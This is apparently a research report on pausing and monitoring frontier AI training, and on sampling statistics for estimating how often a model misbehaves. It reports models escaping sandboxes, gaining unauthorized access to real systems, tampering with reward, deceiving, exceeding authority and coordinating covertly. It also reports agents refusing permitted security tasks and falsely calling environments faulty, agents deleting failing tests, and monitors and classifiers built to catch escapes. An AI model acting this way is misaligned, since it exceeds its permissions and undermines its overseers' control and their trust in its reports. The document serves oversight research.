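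Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, to see how they would affect it. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a few faulty environments do in an ordinary training mix, and Anthropic does not claim that they are the only cause of misbehaviour.

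The summer pause stemmed instead from OpenAI's disclosure of a similar problem in July, which prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems through a misconfigured environment run by another company. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April, so some of this may have gone unnoticed for about three months. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

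Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). For evaluations, it built a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted a version for training so that the model would not be rewarded for evading it. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

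### Making the case before a run continues

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to justify any frontier reinforcement learning run with structured safety documentation before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already covered their use in AI development, including training, as well as release.

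OpenAI's guidelines have three parts, on technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. A developer would therefore have to account for how its staff respond as well as for its software, and an invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a developer expects 40 dangerous attempts during a run. Its monitor catches 95% of them in time, and staff correctly stop 90% of those. The number that get through is

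40 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 5.8

Improving the monitor to 99% brings this down to about 4.4, while improving the staff's response to 99% instead brings it down to about 2.4. A case that reported only the monitor's catch rate would hide the larger problem, the staff's response, which was also the larger problem at OpenAI in June.

It is harder to know whether evidence gathered at one point in training still holds later. An aircraft's design stays fixed while engineers debate its safety case, but a model changes throughout training. GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's alignment tests. In one set of simulated tests, it never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. But its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive and more likely to exceed its authority, and OpenAI cancelled its release the same week it published the proposal. Safety evidence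 for a training run would need an expiry date, or at least a list of changes that would invalidate it.

OpenAI concedes some of this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubting that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. That seems right, but the benefit depends on full implementation. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which is weaker than a requirement.

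### Rules written beforehand and judgement afterwards

Companies already had some stopping rules. A 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient for the risks. Someone still has to judge what counts as insufficient. Of the stops described here, only OpenAI's August pause was publicly tied to a capability threshold written in advance, and the company also cited the Hugging Face attack. The other decisions came after staff saw something going wrong.

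The advantage of relying on judgement is that people can respond to things no rule anticipated. Few people in 2025 would have thought to write a rule about isolated agents leaving one another notes, or about a model addressing an imaginary reviewer. The second behaviour broke no numerical limit, but someone at Anthropic noticed it, and the company lost only three days of training.

But people deciding under pressure tend to let a run continue. The drawbacks of stopping are visible, while the harm it prevents is uncertain, and the person on call may not know what a colleague saw a month earlier. OpenAI is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. If such a list had existed in June, the on-call staff would have had to report the message board to someone more senior, whatever they thought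 of it.

The 30-minute rule combines the two approaches fairly well. People still judge the alert, but the activity stops unless they can show that it is harmless. False alarms will therefore stop some harmless activity, and the rule works only if the monitor raises an alert. It may also be slow. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes and the staff take another 30, an agent has an hour before it is stopped, which is as long as the long-horizon model needed to get its results onto GitHub.

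There is no comparable rule for restarting. After its April freeze, Anthropic required each repaired environment to pass review, and it set exit criteria for the roughly 150 product engineers it had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. But for whole training runs, each company chose its own conditions after the incident and then decided for itself that it had met them.

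## Random and stratified samples that measure how often a system misbehaves

To judge whether a paused run is safe to restart, a company needs to know how often the system misbehaves, and it can't work that out from alerts. In the running example, the monitor flagged 10,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts. Of the flagged transcripts, 20% are harmful, compared with 0.25% of all transcripts in the run.

User reports are also a poor guide to how often a system misbehaves. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Across the rules, this share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

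A team can estimate how often a system misbehaves from a sample of transcripts if every transcript had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The team can then calculate how many transcripts each reviewed one represents. If reviewers pick transcripts on a hunch, those chances are unknown and can't be calculated later.

### What a simple random sample can show

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection. If the true rate is p and the reviewers read n transcripts, the typical distance between their estimate and the truth is the binomial standard error:

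SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If 0.25% of transcripts are harmful, reviewers who read a random sample of 1,000 should expect to find 2.5 harmful ones on average. The standard error is √(0.0025 × 0.9975 / 1,000), or 0.158 percentage points, which is nearly two thirds of the rate itself. In about 8% of such samples, they would find no harmful transcripts.

A random sample with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. If reviewers read 1,000 random transcripts and find none harmful, they can rule out rates above about 0.3% at that confidence level, but a run of one million transcripts could still contain 3,000 harmful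 ones.

The same rule gives the sample size needed to see a rare failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a one-in-10,000 failure, reviewers need about 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 random cases. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of reading. Even rarer failures still matter if the model handles millions of requests. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding rare outputs, is motivated by this problem. It points out that people use deployed models more often, and on more varied inputs, than developers do in testing.

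### Dividing the readings between strata

The monitor's flags are useful here even though most of them are false alarms. The team can treat flagged and unflagged transcripts as two strata, sample each at its own rate, and combine the results in proportion to the size of each stratum:

estimated rate = 0.01 × (harmful share of flagged sample) + 0.99 × (harmful share of unflagged sample)

Its squared standard error is the sum of one term per stratum,

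W_f² S_f² / n_f + W_u² S_u² / n_u

where W is the stratum's share of all transcripts, n is the number of readings in it, and S is the standard deviation of the outcome, √(p(1 − p)). In the flagged stratum, p is 20% and S is 0.4. In the unflagged stratum, p is 500 / 990,000, or about one in 1,980, and S is 0.0225.

With 500 readings in each stratum, the standard error is 0.101 points, down from 0.158. A simple random sample would need about 2,440 readings to reach the same standard error.

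An equal split isn't the best one, though. One more reading in a stratum lowers its term by about W²S²/n². If that gain is larger in one stratum than in the other, moving a reading there reduces the total error, so at the best split the two gains are equal. This means that WS/n is the same in both strata, which gives the rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

n_h = n × W_h S_h / (sum of W S over all strata)

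Here W_f S_f is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0040 and W_u S_u is 0.99 × 0.0225 = 0.0222. Under the rule, reviewers read about 152 flagged transcripts and 848 unflagged ones, and the standard error falls to 0.083 points. Flagged transcripts make up 1% of the run but get 15% of the readings because their outcomes vary much more.

| How the team spends 1,000 readings | Flagged | Unflagged | Harmful transcripts found | Standard error (points) |
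|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 990 | 2.5 | 0.158 |
| Neyman allocation | 152 | 848 | 31 | 0.083 |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 100 | 0.101 |
| Mostly flagged | 900 | 100 | 180 | 0.223 |
| Flagged only | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | no estimate possible |

Neyman allocation, the best split for measuring, is poor at catching harm. An equal split finds 69 more harmful transcripts and adds only 0.018 points of error, which most safety teams would probably accept. The error grows quickly as more of the readings go to flagged transcripts. With 900 flagged readings, the estimate is worse than one from a simple random sample, and with 1,000 there is no estimate.

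Reviewers can partly solve this problem by reading all of the highest-scoring transcripts and a random sample of the rest. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts helps them find failures. To avoid biasing the estimate of how often the system misbehaves, they extrapolate to the unread transcripts only from the random sample.

A standard error calculated from one sample can also be much smaller than the one in the table. Under Neyman allocation, the reviewers expect only 0.43 harmful transcripts among their 848 unflagged readings, so about two times in three they will find none. The usual formula then sets the unflagged rate to zero and gives a standard error of about 0.03 points instead of 0.083. The rule of three is safer in this case. It gives an upper limit of 0.35% for the unflagged rate, or about 3,500 misses.

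*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports the same failure in medical image software, where some confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. With test sets of 50 images and one common type of interval, every interval for accuracy that failed this way came from a dataset in which some classes were much rarer than others.

### Weighting each reading by its chance of selection

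Strata are a special case of a more general method, inverse-probability weighting. If a transcript had a chance π of selection, it counts as 1/π transcripts when it turns up in the sample:

estimated number of harmful transcripts = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the i-th transcript read is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is right on average because a transcript with a 1 in 20 chance of selection turns up a twentieth of the time and then counts 20 times. A transcript with no chance of selection never counts, so the estimate is too low on average by however much harm such transcripts contain.

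With the equal split, each flagged transcript in the sample represents 20 transcripts in the run, and each unflagged one represents 1,980. If the reviewers find 100 harmful transcripts among the flagged and none among the unflagged, they estimate 2,000 in the run. A single harmful unflagged transcript would raise the estimate to 3,980. Dividing 100 by the 1,000 transcripts sampled, without applying the weights, would give a rate of 10%, which is 40 times the true rate.

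The weights also allow every transcript to have its own selection chance. Pinterest's system sets the chance that it samples an item in proportion to

(number of views) × (risk score + ε)

where the risk score comes from the company's existing safety models. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, including items that those models consider harmless. If the scores become less accurate, the estimate gets noisier but stays correct on average, because the weights undo whatever the scores did to the sample.

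The system has run daily for over a year. It measures content on a platform, not the behaviour of an AI learner. A language model does most of the labelling, with expert-labelled cases as a check. Dobi and colleagues report that using the model made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review. Labelling errors matter more as harm gets rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, wrongly labelling one in 1,000 harmless items as harmful nearly doubles the measured rate.

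Researchers can apply the same weighting to outputs from a different model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce the same harm.

### Many machine labels and a few expert ones

Treating the monitor's labels as the truth would give a rate of 1% in the running example, four times too high. Prediction-powered inference uses the expert readings to correct that figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

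estimate = (average machine label over all N cases) − (average of machine label minus expert label over n cases)

They call the second term the rectifier. With a random sample, it should come out near 0.75 points here, which brings 1% down to 0.25%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( σ²(machine − expert)/n + σ²(machine)/N )

where σ² stands for the variance. N is large, so the width depends almost entirely on how much the machine's errors vary. The more accurate the machine, the narrower the interval.

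Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the prediction-powered method with the classical method, which uses expert labels alone. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, the prediction-powered method needed 189 human labels and the classical method needed 449. For a question about protein structure, they needed 316 and 799 labels. The reduction was much smaller for a question about gene expression, from 900 labels to 764.

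The two main conditions are that the expert-labelled cases come at random from the same population as the rest, and that the machine has not learned from them. A team that tunes its monitor on a set of expert readings can't use the same readings to correct it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) relaxes the second condition for teams that have only one small labelled set and need it for both purposes.

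The intervals can also be wider than the classical ones if the machine is inaccurate, as in the running example. The monitor mislabels about 8,500 transcripts, more than three times the number of harmful ones. Using its flags as machine labels gives a standard error of 0.291 points, compared with 0.158 from ignoring the monitor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight λ estimated from the data. Here the best λ is about 0.2, which amounts to treating each flag as a 20% chance of harm, and the standard error falls to 0.145 points. The correction is therefore safe to use but improves little on ignoring the monitor, and Neyman allocation does far better at 0.083.

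Active statistical inference, from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, adds the missing piece by also choosing which cases the experts label. The estimate is the average over all cases of

f(x) + (y − f(x)) × ξ / π(x)

where f(x) is the machine's prediction, y is the expert's label, π(x) is the chance that the expert labels the case, and ξ is 1 if the expert does and 0 if not. Cases without an expert label contribute the prediction alone. Zrnic and Candès show that the best π(x) is proportional to the typical size of the machine's error on cases like x. If the monitor predicts 20% for flagged transcripts and one in 1,980 for the rest, this rule leads straight back to 152 flagged and 848 unflagged readings.

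In a survey on the 2020 US election, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than the classical approach to estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging with the same precision, and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference. In an analysis of age and income in census data, it needed around 80% fewer than the classical approach and over 60% fewer than prediction-powered inference. But when the researchers trained the prediction model on data from only ten people, choosing cases by the model's uncertainty did worse than choosing at random. When they retrained the model as answers came in, the method needed about 30% fewer answers.

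Zrnic and Candès also recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling, so that a case the machine is wrongly sure about keeps a reasonable chance of selection. Otherwise, one surprising label from a case that was very unlikely to be selected can dominate the estimate. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) use all previous labels to choose each new case. They require a similar minimum chance of selection for every remaining case, and they found that their first formula for the error sometimes made the intervals too narrow when there were few labels.

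### How well this works on language models

The most careful comparison on language models favours the simple methods. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, took four sets of model outputs that people had already judged in full, hid the judgements, and revealed only those that each sampling method selected. In three sets, people had chosen between two answers. In the fourth, they had checked whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. The main tests revealed a quarter of the judgements.

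Grouping the outputs into ten strata by automatic score, and sampling each in proportion to its size, helped most reliably. Without the strata, the average squared error was 7% to 62% larger on the preference data and nearly three times as large for one of the question-answering systems. After stratification, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human judgements, reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%, because stratifying had already captured most of the information in the scores.

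Liu and colleagues set uneven quotas with a version of Neyman's rule, using the automatic scores to estimate how much human judgements would vary in each stratum. Results differed widely across the 19 systems, from a 49.5% reduction in squared error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, which implied little variation, so the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 readings to five. But people had found the evidence adequate for only 77% of those answers.

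A team that trusts its monitor too much can make the same mistake. Suppose the team believes that only one in 100,000 unflagged transcripts is harmful, when the true rate is one in 1,980. Under Neyman's rule, it would read 561 flagged transcripts and 439 unflagged ones, and the standard error would be 0.107 points, worse than with an equal split. If the team believed the monitor missed nothing, it would read no unflagged transcripts under the rule and would never find out that it was wrong.

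*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) presents a method meant to protect against such misplaced confidence. In a version that Liu and colleagues adapted for their data, it beat uniform sampling with the same pilot labels for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat proportional strata for only four. They advise starting with proportional strata and a weighted average, and asking for evidence before adding anything more elaborate. This suits human preferences, which are rarely lopsided. In the running example, proportional strata would leave only ten flagged readings and an error of 0.145 points. With harm this rare, I expect some oversampling of flags to be worth the risk, as long as the unflagged stratum keeps a generous minimum.

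Better machine labels would help all of these methods, because current ones still need a lot of correction. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots' answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) works out how many human ratings a study needs when a language model supplies the rest, but it still treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment.

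### A fresh sample after each update

All of these tests used fixed outputs, but a model that is still learning needs a fresh sample after each update. Pooling old and new samples can hide a change. For example, if the rate of harmful outputs was 0.25% at five checkpoints and doubled to 0.5% at the sixth, equal samples from all six would average 0.29%.

The team can still use the last checkpoint's results to decide how many flagged and unflagged transcripts to read from the next one, then estimate the new rate from new readings alone. The quotas cannot bias the estimate because they are fixed before anyone sees the new outcomes. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues used pilot labels both to set quotas and in the final estimate, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

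A fresh sample of a thousand readings takes 83 hours at five minutes each, so with a new checkpoint every five hours, as at Cursor, about 17 people would have to read around the clock. Even then, if harm doubled in both strata, from 0.25% to 0.5% overall, an ordinary test at the 5% level would miss the change more often than not. With Neyman's quotas set from the old checkpoint, the difference between the two checkpoints' estimates would have a standard error of 0.142 percentage points, and the rise of 0.25 points is less than twice that.

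### Checking repeatedly without crying wolf

Frequent checks also create false alarms. If a team tests each of 20 checkpoints at the 5% level and none of them has got worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that keeps adding to one sample until the result looks alarming also has a good chance of a false alarm, because an ordinary confidence interval holds only for a sample size chosen in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains.

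A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true rate at once with a stated probability. The team may then look whenever it likes and stop whenever it likes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after n cases extends on either side of the estimate by

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

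Here π is the usual constant and δ is the total chance of error. The terms δₙ add up to δ over all sample sizes, so each look at the data uses part of the allowed error. After 1,000 readings with δ = 5%, the interval extends 9.5 percentage points either way, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of bound with a single look. Both intervals are too wide to measure a rate of 0.25%, because the formula must hold for any rate, including 50%, where outcomes vary most.

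A test designed for low rates does much better. Suppose the team wants an alarm if the harmful rate rises above 0.25%, and worries most about a rise to 1%. It keeps a running number, called an e-value, that starts at 1. After each randomly chosen transcript, it multiplies the number by

- 0.01 / 0.0025 = 4 if the transcript is harmful
- 0.99 / 0.9975 = 0.9925 if it is harmless

As long as the true rate is 0.25% or lower, these multipliers average at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it. Three harmful transcripts in the first 100 would bring the number to 4³ × 0.9925⁹⁷, or about 31, and set off the alarm.

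The alarm comes after roughly 470 readings if the rate has risen to 1%, but after about 3,100 if it has only doubled to 0.5%, even with multipliers tuned to that rate. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) reduces the number of expert labels by adding machine predictions and choosing each case to label with a known probability, much as active inference does. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to pick the most informative benchmark questions for a new model, and keeps its intervals valid at every step.

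Such a test can remain valid when the model is updated, because the team can test the claim that every checkpoint stays at or below 0.25%. If that claim is true, the multipliers average at most 1 whichever checkpoint produced the transcript. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) develops an alarm of this kind for a deployed service in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. Earlier monitors of this type were designed for one fixed model, but this one lets the operator change the system as often as it likes, provided that it sets the configuration and the multipliers before the next question arrives.

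However, the alarm is slower after a long period with little misbehavior. After 1,000 readings at 0.25%, the running number has typically fallen to about 0.02, and a rise to 1% would then take about 1,100 readings to detect instead of 470. The team could reset the number to 1 after each update, but each update would then have its own 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at 5% over 20 updates (just over four days at Cursor's pace), the team would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 400, and detection would take about 940 readings.

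## Targeted samples that find failures or teach the system

In the running example, a random sample of a thousand transcripts contains only two or three harmful ones, which is too few for engineers who want to understand a failure or train the system to avoid it. A sample deliberately skewed toward failures serves them better, as long as nobody uses it to estimate how often the system misbehaves.

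How reviewers should skew a sample depends on its purpose. To find failures, they need transcripts that will show them something they don't yet know, whereas to teach the system they need cases whose labels will change its behaviour most. The system may need a hundred examples of a known failure before it stops repeating it, even though reviewers learn nothing new from the hundredth.

### Where reviewers look first

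A high monitor score is the obvious reason to open a transcript, but there are others. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects current practice from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations. It deals mainly with evaluations, in which a system attempts set tasks and receives a score, but most of its advice also applies to training runs. The table lists its main suggestions, with a likely reason for each.

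| Transcripts to open | What they may reveal |
|---|---|
| Very high or very low scores | A striking success or failure, or a broken scorer |
| Scores just above or below the pass mark | An unclear scoring rule |
| Very different scores on repeated attempts at one task | Unstable behaviour |
| Tool errors, or runs close to a length limit | Faulty tools or a badly designed task |
| Successes in suspiciously few steps | An unintended shortcut |
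| Hard tasks solved while easier ones fail | A shortcut, or a wrong difficulty rating |

Suspiciously short successes matter most when a system is still learning, because a shortcut earns the full reward and the next update reinforces it.

Dubois and colleagues give an example from a set of hacking challenges on which models had scored unexpectedly low. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed clear refusals that were worded differently, so they had a language model classify the transcripts instead. When they checked its results by hand, they found agents that had given up without refusing, claiming the challenge was unsolvable or the computer environment was faulty. They then widened the definition of a refusal to include these.

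Targeted reading is good for this kind of discovery. It produced a hypothesis, then a better definition, and the count came later. But the guide acknowledges that the choice of signs to look for still rests largely on informal experience, and it calls for studies that compare strategies.

### Clustering and novelty search

The transcripts with the highest monitor scores may all show the same failure, so reviewers can use clustering to sort transcripts into groups and read some from each. Software converts each transcript into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups transcripts with similar embeddings. Suppose it sorts the 10,000 flagged transcripts into 50 groups, one with only 30 members. Reading 20 transcripts from each group would include 20 of those 30, whereas a random sample of the same total size, 1,000, would include about three.

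Novelty search doesn't need groups. It gives each unread transcript the score

novelty = distance to the nearest transcript that reviewers have already read

Reviewers read the transcript with the highest score, the software recalculates the scores, and the process repeats. Sener and Savarese used a similar rule in 2018 to choose images for people to label. After a model update, reviewers can apply the rule to the new transcripts and count the old ones as read, so that they see the biggest changes early.

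Both methods depend on what the embedding captures. If it mostly reflects the topic, a transcript in which a coding agent quietly deletes a failing test will be embedded near thousands of ordinary coding transcripts. The most distant transcripts may just be garbled. Computing the embedding from the agent's actions instead of its prose should help separate the deleted-test transcript from the ordinary ones, but reviewers would still have to sort through the garbled ones.

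### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A team may also want to know how bad the worst case will be once millions of people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the most dangerous prompts in a small random sample. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts looks safe if someone tries it once, but its probability of producing harm is not zero. The method uses those small probabilities:

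1. Draw perhaps 1,000 prompts at random from the kind the model will receive.
2. For each prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model's response shows the harmful behaviour. The software can sample many responses, or compute the probability of one specified harmful answer directly.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b.
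5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if −ln p is 8 at the one-in-100 level and 4 at the one-in-1,000 level, it halves with each further tenfold increase.

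| Number of prompts | −ln p of the worst prompt | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

Someone who tried each of the 1,000 sampled prompts once would probably see no harmful output. But the method forecasts that one prompt among 100,000 would produce harmful output more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were so small that the average error was still less than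 two percentage points.

A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

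Harm can also be likely when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 = 63%

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the sample, which would no longer hold if an attacker studied the model and adapted. Flagged transcripts cannot replace the random sample, because the line relates each score to its share of all prompts. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, far short of the billions of requests a popular model receives.

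Each new checkpoint also needs a new forecast, which requires many responses. The more realistic test used a million, 100 for each of 10,000 prompts. An alternative is to search directly for prompts that cause harm, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others outside the area searched.

### Choosing the cases that teach most

Uncertainty sampling asks people to label the cases on which the system's prediction is least certain. For a choice between two options, that means a predicted probability close to 50%. Another approach trains an ensemble, the group of networks whose variance served as an alarm in ThriftyDAgger, and asks about the cases on which they disagree. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives a simple formula for the disagreement. If a fraction v of the networks prefers one option, it is

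v × (1 − v)

which is largest when the votes split evenly.

In this hypothetical example, a robot arm is learning to stack plates, and five reward models compare three pairs of video clips. The numbers are each model's predicted chance that a person will prefer clip A.

| Clip A and clip B | Five predictions | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical stacks | 0.52, 0.53, 0.51, 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
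| Fast but noisy, slow but quiet | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Arm hides a broken plate from the camera, plates wobble but stay whole | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the nearly identical stacks because 0.52 is closest to 0.5. But the stacks are about equal, so the person's answer is nearly random and teaches the models little. Disagreement sampling picks the fast and slow clips, where the answer will show that at least two of the models are wrong. Neither rule picks the clip with the hidden plate, although all five models are wrong about it.

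In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used disagreement among reward models to choose which clips people compared. While a simulated robot or an Atari player practised, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and usually chose between them within five seconds. The software drew ten times as many pairs as it would show, used three reward models to predict which clip a person would prefer in each, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's experience, and 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks.

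It is unclear how much the selection contributed. Some tasks went better when the researchers chose pairs at random, and they call their rule a crude approximation. They show the differences only as learning curves, averaged over five runs per robot task and three per game. The small size of the ensemble is a likely weakness. With three models, the formula above gives 0 for a unanimous vote and 2/9 for any split vote, so it can't rank the split pairs.

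The timing of people's answers had a clearer effect. If all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward models were never trained on the behaviour that the learner developed later. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### Active and random selection in language models

Active selection, in which software picks the cases for labelling, has had mixed results in preference training for language models. The largest claim comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a model writes 16 responses to each prompt and the software selects the pair on which 100 small networks disagree most. In one example, which asked for the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most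 informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, Asghari and colleagues' method matched conventional training on 200,000. But the conventional method collected all its comparisons from the original model, whereas the new one updated the model after every 64 prompts, so some of the tenfold reduction comes from continual updating rather than the choice of pairs. The fair control, which updates continually but chooses pairs at random, also beat conventional training and did worse than active selection, but the paper shows the gap only as a curve. A larger reward model stood in for the human raters and also judged the results. The paper's thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

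In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts fixed and varied only how the software chose two responses from a pool written by 30 models. A language model again supplied the labels. The table shows the gain over the starting model, in points out of 100, for a language model fine-tuned on the data and for a separate reward model.

| How the software chose the pair | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
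|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that both look good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that looks good and one that looks bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a small and a large model from one family | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for fine-tuning or 2 points for reward models. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning and no better for reward models. Pairs with a large difference in quality worked much better, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of them improved a model more than training on 60,000 random pairs. The fixed pairing in the last row needed no judge and gave the best fine-tuning result, but it did badly for reward models. Contrast between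 the responses seems to have mattered more than the system's uncertainty.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a rule that picks the prompts on which the model is least certain and then, for those prompts, the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training. On a task about harmless answers, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, random selection won for all three models:

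- 85.5% against 78.5% for Llama-3.2-3B
- 85.1% against 66.4% for Qwen3-1.7B
- 68.5% against 65.1% for Gemma-2B

With a strong open reward model as the judge, the differences ranged from 4.4 points in favour of random selection to 0.6 points against it.

Active selection did help where training was fragile. With a safety-focused reward model as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general ability tests under random selection, though the three runs differed widely. It lost none under active selection. In one failed run, the model ended up returning empty answers to every test prompt while its win rate with that judge rose above 70%, so a high win rate can be a symptom of the failure.

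Large contrasts between responses helped in Melikidze and colleagues' study but not in Oh and colleagues', perhaps because responses from 30 different models vary more than several responses from one small model. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses already carry enough information for random pairs to work. They tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

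They also object to the computing time, because active selection took 181 seconds per round and random selection took 9. That difference matters when software supplies the labels. But if an expert spends five minutes on each label, the three extra minutes per round are worthwhile as long as the selection saves even one label.

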